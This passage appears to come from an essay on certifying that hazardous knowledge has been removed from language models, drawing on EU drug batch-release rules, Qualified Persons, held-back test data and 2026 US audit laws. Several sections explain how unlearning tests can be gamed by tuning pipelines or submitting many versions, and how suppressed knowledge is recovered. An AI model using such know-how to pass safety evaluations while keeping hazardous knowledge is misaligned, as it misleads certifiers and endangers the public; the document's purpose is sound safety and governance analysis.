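| 0% | 5% | 63% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 46% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 1.7% |

With a good process, the chance of a defect is 5 per cent even if the test catches nothing. With the bad one, the test has to catch about 97 per cent of defects to reach the same 5 per cent, and 99.4 per cent to reach 1 per cent.

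The 63 per cent is a worst-case bound, the highest failure rate that three successful runs cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence. The true rate could easily be 5 per cent. Estimating it requires an assumption about the process before the first run. Someone who initially thought all failure rates equally likely would, after three successes, put the chance of failure on the next run at 20 per cent. A pass on a test that catches half of all defects would lower that to 11 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but the 46 per cent figure starts from the worst-case bound, and the 11 per cent figure depends on a starting assumption that others might reject.

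Even the bound of 63 per cent assumes that the developer knows the three earlier models were sound. The developer may know only that they passed the same weak test. If that test catches half of all defective models, three defective models in a row would still pass one time in eight. Three passes therefore could not rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a pipeline that produces only defective models. Validation runs need a better test than the one used at release, which is another reason to run them on small models that the developer can compare with clean ones.

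Several tests together can catch more defective models than a single test. If two tests each catch half of all defective models and their misses are independent, together they catch 75 per cent. If both miss the same models, the second test adds nothing. An exam and a prompt attack are likely to miss some of the same models, because both depend on the answers the model gives.

The value of s also depends on where someone measured it. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) describes an AI tool that a drug company used to grade the seriousness of deviations. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. Reports from the packaging site did not contain words such as "sterile", and the tool graded every deviation there as low or medium risk, including some that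 were serious. Each grade looked plausible to the staff who approved it, and reviewers noticed the error only when they compared a few months of results. Similarly, a test might catch 90 per cent of defects left by one unlearning method and far fewer left by another, and a certifier with a single model would not have a series of results to compare.

### Tuning a pipeline to its tests

Drug companies adjust their processes until batches pass, and this usually improves the product. If a chemist changes the purification step and the measured impurity falls, the tablets contain less of it. But if a developer changes an unlearning method and the exam score falls, the new method may have removed knowledge or may only be better at suppressing it. If the developer keeps adjusting until the model passes, the remaining defects will tend to be ones the test cannot detect, so s falls even though the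 questions and the pass mark have not changed.

Simply trying many versions has a similar effect. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of defective models, and a developer has a method that always leaves the knowledge in place. The developer tries ten versions of it and submits the first that passes. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65 per cent

So the test now stops this developer only 35 per cent of the time, even though nobody has cheated. With p at 5 per cent, the chance that a passing model is defective rises from 0.5 to 3.3 per cent.

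Unlearning researchers often have little protection against this. Chew and colleagues compared eight earlier benchmarks for models that take both pictures and text. Five tested the models on the same data used for unlearning, and the other three only partly separated the two. When Chew and colleagues held back some examples of what the model was supposed to forget, the model in some cases did noticeably better on those than on the examples used for unlearning, which showed that it had partly learned to fail on particular examples.

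The gap was much smaller for text-only questions, which is somewhat reassuring for a certifier of language models. Chew and colleagues also accept that testing on the same data may be adequate if the target is an exact string, such as a password. Hazardous knowledge differs from a password because people can ask about the same laboratory method in many ways.

Some scores also reward the wrong behaviour. *K-Bench* points out that a model that refuses to answer questions about the forgotten authors in TOFU gets a high score for forgetting, even if someone could recover the facts by other means. TOFU is one of three benchmarks that dominate the field, and a public toolkit combines all three with 13 unlearning methods. The toolkit makes research easier to compare, but it also makes it easy to tune a method to the tests a certifier would be most likely to choose.

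### Held-back tests and independent testers

Drug regulators have drafted rules meant to keep the data used to test an AI model out of its development, and a certifier of knowledge removal would also want to do this. The rules are in PIC/S's *Annex 22*, published for consultation in 2025, which covers AI models used in making medicines, for example to decide which products to reject. *Annex 22* would bar large language models from critical uses in manufacturing and does not address certifying what they know. According to Pharmaceutical Online, it was still a draft by November 2026 and had attracted about 1,300 comments.

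Under the draft, if a company sets test data aside before training, the staff who develop the model could never see those data. The company would have to log all access to the data, keep no copies elsewhere, and record when and how many times it used them. Anyone who had seen the test data could not help train that model. If the organisation were too small to separate staff this way, that person could work on training only alongside a colleague who had not seen the data.

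A certifier could apply most of these rules directly. The developer would get practice questions for tuning the pipeline, and the certifier would keep a separate, secret set for the release decision. This would keep s closer to its original value, because the developer cannot tune the pipeline to questions it has not seen.

Held-back questions give less protection each time they are used, because a developer who submits ten versions learns something from each result, even if the certifier reveals only whether the model passed. The certifier should therefore record every attempt and use new questions for later ones. These should also come from different writers or sources, since a held-back question from the same collection may contain the same accidental patterns as the practice questions. PIC/S's draft advises against generating test data with AI unless the company can fully justify it.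 Following that advice would make replacement questions slower and more expensive to produce.

Independent testers would help because they gain nothing if the model passes and may think of attacks that the developer's staff did not. The developer should not see their tests, but the testers should see the pipeline, because a good test may require knowledge of the unlearning method. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* found that the success of retraining varied significantly when the retraining text had a different format from the text used in unlearning, even if both contained the same information.

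The process record needs an independent check as well, because a fault in it can now prevent release. The European Commission requires at least two independent checks of sterilisation records, either by two people or by a validated computer system and a person.

The certifier should set the criteria before anyone tests the model. PIC/S would require an approved plan that sets out the measures, the acceptance limits and every step of the test, and the company would have to justify leaving out any test data. For knowledge removal, the plan should also limit the number of attempts and list the process faults that qualify for an exception. Without such a plan, a certifier who expected a score of 28 per cent and got 31 could decide afterwards that 32 was a reasonable limit. The model would then pass a test it should have failed, and the value of s used to justify the release would no longer be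 correct.

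## Who signs the certificate and what it covers

Criteria fixed in advance are of little use unless someone has the authority to hold back a model that fails them. In the European Union, the Qualified Person has this authority over batches of medicine.

### The office of the Qualified Person

A drug factory needs a manufacturing authorisation, a licence separate from the marketing authorisation for each medicine. *Directive 2001/83/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2001), the EU's main law on medicines for people, requires a company to have the services of at least one Qualified Person (QP) to get this licence.

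EU law also normally requires a QP to have completed a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a closely related subject, and two years of practical work at a licensed manufacturer, including laboratory analysis of medicines. Under the European Commission's Annex 16, QPs must know in detail the steps they take responsibility for, and should be able to prove that they have kept up with the products, the technology and changes to GMP.

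Annex 16 requires the QP to ensure only three things personally before certifying a batch. The factory's licence must permit the certification, the company must have met any further requirements of national law, and the certification must be recorded in a register. The QP is also responsible for 21 other points but may delegate the work to trained staff or outside contractors. Several concern the process. For example, manufacturing and testing must match the marketing authorisation, every process must still be in its validated state, and someone must have evaluated the effect of any change. Others concern the particular batch, such as complete records and test results that meet the specification. The QP must also have documentation of the whole supply chain, preferably a diagram that goes back to the makers of the starting materials.

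Nobody could check all this alone, so the QP relies on the company's quality system. The European Commission accepts this reliance if the QP has continuing assurance that it is well founded. The QP may also rely on audits of suppliers by outside firms, but the audit report must describe in detail what the auditors examined, someone must assess and approve it in writing, and the QP must have access to the documents needed to review it. If the audit could critically affect the product's quality, the QP should know its outcome before certifying a batch.

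A batch may pass through several factories. The QP at each EU site can sign a statement that the site did its part properly, and the QP who certifies the finished batch can take these statements into account. The QPs must agree in writing who is responsible for what, including who judges the effect of deviations.

The register entry shows that the batch met the legal requirements, and the company must keep it available to inspectors for at least five years. If the company later recalls the batch, investigators can quickly find out who certified it and which records that person relied on.

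QPs can be penalised personally for failing in these duties. EU law requires each member state to enforce the duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and allows it to suspend a QP once proceedings against them have begun. National law determines whether a QP can also be fined or prosecuted. But the company that holds the marketing authorisation remains ultimately responsible for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime. A QP who correctly certifies a batch would not normally be held responsible for a side effect that nobody had discovered.

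### The 2026 reform of EU medicines law

A new directive will soon replace the 2001 directive. The European Parliament adopted it on 25 November 2026, according to Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026). RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) gives 23 December 2026 as the date the reform formally enters into force, and Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* (2026) gives December 2028 as the date from which most of it applies. The existing rules continue in the meantime, according to Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026).

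Under the Council of the EU's compromise text for the reform, a manufacturer must still show that it has at least one QP. It must give QPs the resources and access they need, including access to electronic systems at small satellite factories that a central site supervises. It must also tell the regulator immediately if it replaces a QP unexpectedly. The conditions for qualifying as a QP move to an annex but are not significantly relaxed, according to ECA Academy's *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*.

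### The American quality unit and state laboratories

The United States has no equivalent of the QP. Federal regulations require each manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject every batch. The unit reviews the production records before release and makes sure that any errors have been fully investigated. It may consist of one person or a large department. Its members need suitable education and experience, but the law does not require a degree.

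A department can draw on more kinds of expertise than one person and does not stop work when someone is ill. But no single person has to stake their professional standing on the release. American law can still hold individuals responsible. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, under a statute that also covers drugs. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended the problem, because he had the authority to prevent it.

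For some medicines, EU countries require a state laboratory to check the batch before it goes on sale, in addition to the QP's certificate. This is called official control authority batch release. The Council of the EU's text allows it for live vaccines, vaccines for infants, other immunological products in public health programmes, and medicines made from human blood or plasma. It is also allowed for immunological products made with new technology, usually for a transitional period. The manufacturer sends samples and test records, and the laboratory normally has 30 days to complete the check, or 60 if necessary. Once one country has found that a batch conforms, the others must recognise the result.

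Several reasons for checking vaccines this way also apply to language models. A healthy infant gains less from any single dose than a sick patient does from treatment, so there is less reason to tolerate a bad batch. Biological products vary, and regulators have less experience with new technology. A state laboratory could repeat the recovery tests on each of the most capable models, and stop checking a type of model once it had a good record. The laboratory would probably need more than 30 days.

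### What a certifier of models would need

A certifier who could only chat with the model could not run most of the tests described so far. The recovery tests require the weights, including a copy from before unlearning. To check the process, the certifier also needs the training records, the filter's logs and enough of the data to look for hazardous documents that the filter missed. The certifier could inspect all this on the developer's own computers to reduce the risk of theft.

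A certifier would also need to understand both the hazard and machine learning. A virologist might spot the critical step in a harmless-looking protocol but miss that a learning rate makes an attack too weak, and a machine learning engineer might do the reverse. Few people are expert in both, so it would be useful to divide the sign-off, as is done for batches that pass through several factories. A virologist could sign for the list of topics and the test questions, and an engineer for the training records and recovery tests. The person who signed the final certificate would need to know enough about both subjects to notice anything that neither statement covered.

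The developer could still do some of the testing if someone checked it. MHRA's *Annex 16 QP certification and batch release* (2017), a set of answers from an inspector at the UK medicines regulator, describes a similar arrangement for imported drugs. An importer that wants to use samples taken at a foreign factory first tests them alongside samples taken after arrival. Even after the results justify relying on the factory's samples, the importer tests some batches at random, and the factory should not know in advance which ones. A certifier could likewise repeat some of the developer's tests, chosen at random and not announced in advance.

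The certifier needs the power to block a release. An uncertified batch of tablets stays in quarantine even if the sales department objects to the QP's decision. For a model, the certifier could hold a digital key that the developer's public servers need to load the file. The law would also have to forbid release without the certificate, because a developer could get around the key by rebuilding its servers or publishing the weights elsewhere. If a regulator had to be told whenever a certifier left unexpectedly, as with QPs, it would be harder to dismiss one for refusing to sign.

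### Whether the certifier can work for the developer

A QP typically works for the manufacturer or under contract to it, and so may be reluctant to stop the company from selling an expensive product. This concern would be stronger for a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

There are good reasons for the arrangement, though. Someone who works at the factory can see a problem while it is still cheap to fix, and hears about things that never get recorded. A developer's own staff would probably notice a failing filter in the first week of training, whereas an outsider who arrived at the end would find only a log. Drug companies also want to avoid bad batches because patients complain, inspectors visit and recalls are expensive.

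That last reason is weaker for language models. A patient harmed by a tablet can often trace the harm to the manufacturer, but the victims of a weapon might never learn that a model had helped to make it. A developer would therefore suffer less from a wrong certificate than a drug company does. Because the market and the courts would put less pressure on an employee to be honest, the law would have to do more.

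Hiring an outside firm does not remove the conflict, because the developer chooses and pays the firm. If the contract is renewed annually, an auditor who refuses a certificate may lose the client. A regulator could assign the auditor and collect the fee, but that auditor might not know the pipeline well enough to judge it. It may be best to divide the work, as the EU does with vaccines. An employee with legal protection would sign for the process, and a laboratory that the developer did not choose would run the recovery tests.

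### The auditing arrangements of 2026

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the developers of the most powerful AI models, under Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Each developer must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large enough, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models, and checks whether the developer complies with the Act and reviews its internal controls for ensuring compliance.

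According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the bill bars the auditor from having any financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, which cannot depend on the result. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in part, according to Wilson Sonsini. Whether "reasonably necessary" covers the model's weights would depend on what the auditor had to establish. An auditor who only compared written procedures with the records might not need them.

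Drug inspectors can see the QP's register, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that no Illinois agency has an explicit right to the unredacted audit reports. The developer must keep the reports while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. The Act also protects people inside the company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who reported and quarterly summaries to the directors.

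The Illinois audit is more like a factory inspection than batch release. It happens once a year, however many models the developer releases, so a model could be in use for months before an auditor looked at how the company made it. According to the summary of the Act in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a developer must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model. That report is the closest equivalent to a batch document, but the developer writes it itself.

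These summaries describe no requirement that developers remove hazardous knowledge, but the Act does require each large developer to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks and how it reduces them. If a developer's framework said that it filters virology protocols out of its training data, an auditor would presumably have to check whether it did. If the framework promised nothing about removal, the auditor would have nothing to check on the subject. It is less clear whether an auditor would also check that a filter worked. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as examining model risks and mitigations, which suggests a look at results. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes a check on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act,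 which a developer could do even if its filter worked badly.

Two Californian bills focus on who does the checking. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A certificate would have given the developer a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. It would have applied to a particular model, which makes it closer to a removal certificate than anything in the Illinois law. But the legal defence would have given developers a reason to seek the most lenient certifier. An early version of AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by them, somewhat like the professional oversight of QPs. Legislators later amended both bills, so these details may not match any duty in force. Neither early version set a standard for removing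 knowledge.

The other arrangements are promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so an auditor's refusal would not by itself stop a release. Earlier that month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator could watch a removal pipeline as it ran, which an annual auditor cannot do. The evaluator would see the process as a QP does, but would lack the QP's authority without the power to refuse release. As reported,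 neither the accord nor the pledges set a standard for knowledge removal.

### A draft removal certificate

A batch certificate for a medicine fits on one page because the marketing authorisation already contains the specification, the test methods and the approved process. Language models have no equivalent document, so a removal certificate would have to include more. The entries below are invented.

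| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model A, version 2; SHA-256 hash of the complete release package |
| Claim | Within the effort stated below, nobody raised the score on 1,000 held-back virology questions above 30 per cent |
| Pipeline | Protocol version 3.2, approved before training; hashes of the filtered dataset and the forget set |
| Tests and effort | Four specialists with full access to the weights; six weeks; 1,000 hours of computing time; the same attacks recovered the knowledge from 19 of 20 control models |
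| Deviations | Filter offline for 40 minutes; staff filtered the 12,000 affected documents again before training |
| Exclusions | Web search; documents supplied by the user; practical skills; languages other than English; any altered copy of the weights |
| Expiry | 12 months after signature, or sooner if a published method breaks the claim |
| Certifier | Name, employer, source of payment, signature and date |

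Anyone who downloads the weights can check that they have the certified version by computing the file's fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, with a common method such as SHA-256. The release package should include the settings and the program that splits text into fragments, since changes to these can also affect what the model produces. A person who uses the model through a website cannot compute the hash and has to rely on the developer or an inspector to confirm that the servers are running the certified file.

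The claim is deliberately narrow. It reports what a particular group of people failed to do, so a reader can compare their effort with a likely attacker's. A claim that the model is "free of hazardous virology knowledge" would be easier to understand, but no test could support it. The control models still held suppressed knowledge, so they serve as positive controls for the attacks.

The certificate should list deviations even when the certifier has excused them. A later investigator may find that the 12,000 documents did matter, and would want to know which other models had a similar fault. The certificate states exclusions mainly to stop customers from reading too much into the claim.

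The attacks, the held-back questions and the precise list of removed topics would have to stay confidential. An attacker could learn from the list what is worth looking for. The certifier could publish the certificate and keep these details in an annex for regulators. The Illinois rules on redacted reports are a partial precedent, but a regulator would need an explicit right to read the annex.

A certificate could also spare a developer from repeating the tests in every country. Drug regulators have agreed on a standard batch certificate for medicines that move between countries with mutual recognition agreements. ECA Academy's *EU GMP Guide* explains that the certificate attests that the batch meets its specifications and that the company made it in accordance with the importing country's marketing authorisation. This works because the importing country has already specified what it will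 accept. Countries that disagreed about which knowledge was hazardous would have trouble accepting each other's certificates for models.

### How long a certificate could last

Companies set a medicine's expiry date by measuring how fast it deteriorates. In a stability study, the company stores batches at a controlled temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals. If the 500 mg tablets lose an average of 5 mg of paracetamol a year, they would reach the lower limit of 475 mg in five years. But the measurements are few and imprecise, and the true loss might be as high as 8 mg a year. At that rate, the tablets would reach the limit in about three years (25 mg ÷ 8 mg a year), so the company would base the shelf life on three years.

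Companies also store samples in hotter, damper conditions, typically 40 °C and 75 per cent humidity for six months, to speed up deterioration. Even with good results, the long-standing ICH approach lets a company extend the shelf life by at most 12 months beyond its data from normal storage, so a three-year claim would need two years of those data. ICH adopted a new stability guideline, Q1, in November 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *EU Council Agrees on Position for the Pharma Package*.

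For a model, what changes is how cheaply someone can recover the knowledge. If that cost halves at a steady rate, the certificate could last for

time to expiry = halving time × log₂(recovery cost at release ÷ minimum cost)

If recovery costs $400,000 at release and the specification requires at least $100,000, the cost can halve twice and still meet it. The certificate could therefore last two years if the cost halves every 12 months, or one year if it halves every six.

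Nobody has measured that halving time. The drug company can extrapolate because the same chemical reactions continue at much the same rate, whereas a single new attack could suddenly cut the cost of recovery by 90%. An evaluator can imitate future attackers by spending more money and time than present ones would, much as the drug company heats a product to speed up its ageing, but cannot use a method nobody has invented. The expiry date would therefore be a date for retesting, not a forecast that the model would stay safe until then.

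Drug companies keep testing batches after release. They normally add at least one batch of each strength and type of packaging to the stability programme every year, and keep samples of every batch until at least a year after its expiry date. Before certifying a new batch, the QP has to ensure that the latest stability data still support certification. A certifier of language models could keep a copy of each model's weights and attack it every year with the newest methods. If last year's model failed, the certifier should hesitate to certify this year's model from the same pipeline, even if the new one had passed its own tests.

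### Retrained copies and recalls

Many customers fine-tune a model before they use it, which changes the hash, so the certificate no longer covers the model. The European Commission's rules on repackaged medicine suggest a way to handle this. A company that buys medicine in one EU country and repackages it for sale in another needs approval from the second country's authorities, and a QP has to certify the repackaged batch. This QP certifies the repackaging without certifying the original manufacture again. A certifier could similarly issue a supplement for a fine-tuned model after checking the customer's data and repeating the recovery tests.

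Fine-tuning is a bigger problem than repackaging because it changes the weights, whereas a new carton does not alter the tablets. Even harmless training data can bring back some removed knowledge. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning on its own servers could refuse to run a model without the supplement. If the developer has published the weights, it could only make the supplement a condition of the licence, which a person planning to make a weapon would ignore.

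Recalls have the same weakness. When a batch is defective, the company uses its distribution records to find the wholesalers and pharmacies that received it, and in serious cases also warns patients. Nearly everyone who has the product wants to return it or throw it away. If someone discovered a cheap way to recover weapons knowledge from a published model, the developer could ask cloud companies and download sites to remove their copies. But people who wanted the knowledge would keep their copies, and would learn from the recall notice that they were worth keeping.

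For published weights, honest users can use an expiry date to decide when to stop relying on the certificate, but the date has no effect on the files. The developer would have to ensure that the model meets the specification for as long as anyone might want to misuse it. If recovering the removed knowledge had to cost at least $100,000 after ten years, and the cost halved every year, it would have to cost about $100 million at release. Removal alone probably could not make recovery nearly that expensive.

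A certificate might stay valid longer if it claimed that recovering the removed knowledge costs at least as much as teaching it to a similar model that never had it. Cheaper computing would lower both costs, so the claim could remain true while the dollar figures fell. It would still fail if someone found a trick that worked only on suppressed knowledge, and it would provide little reassurance once teaching any capable model to help with a weapon became cheap.
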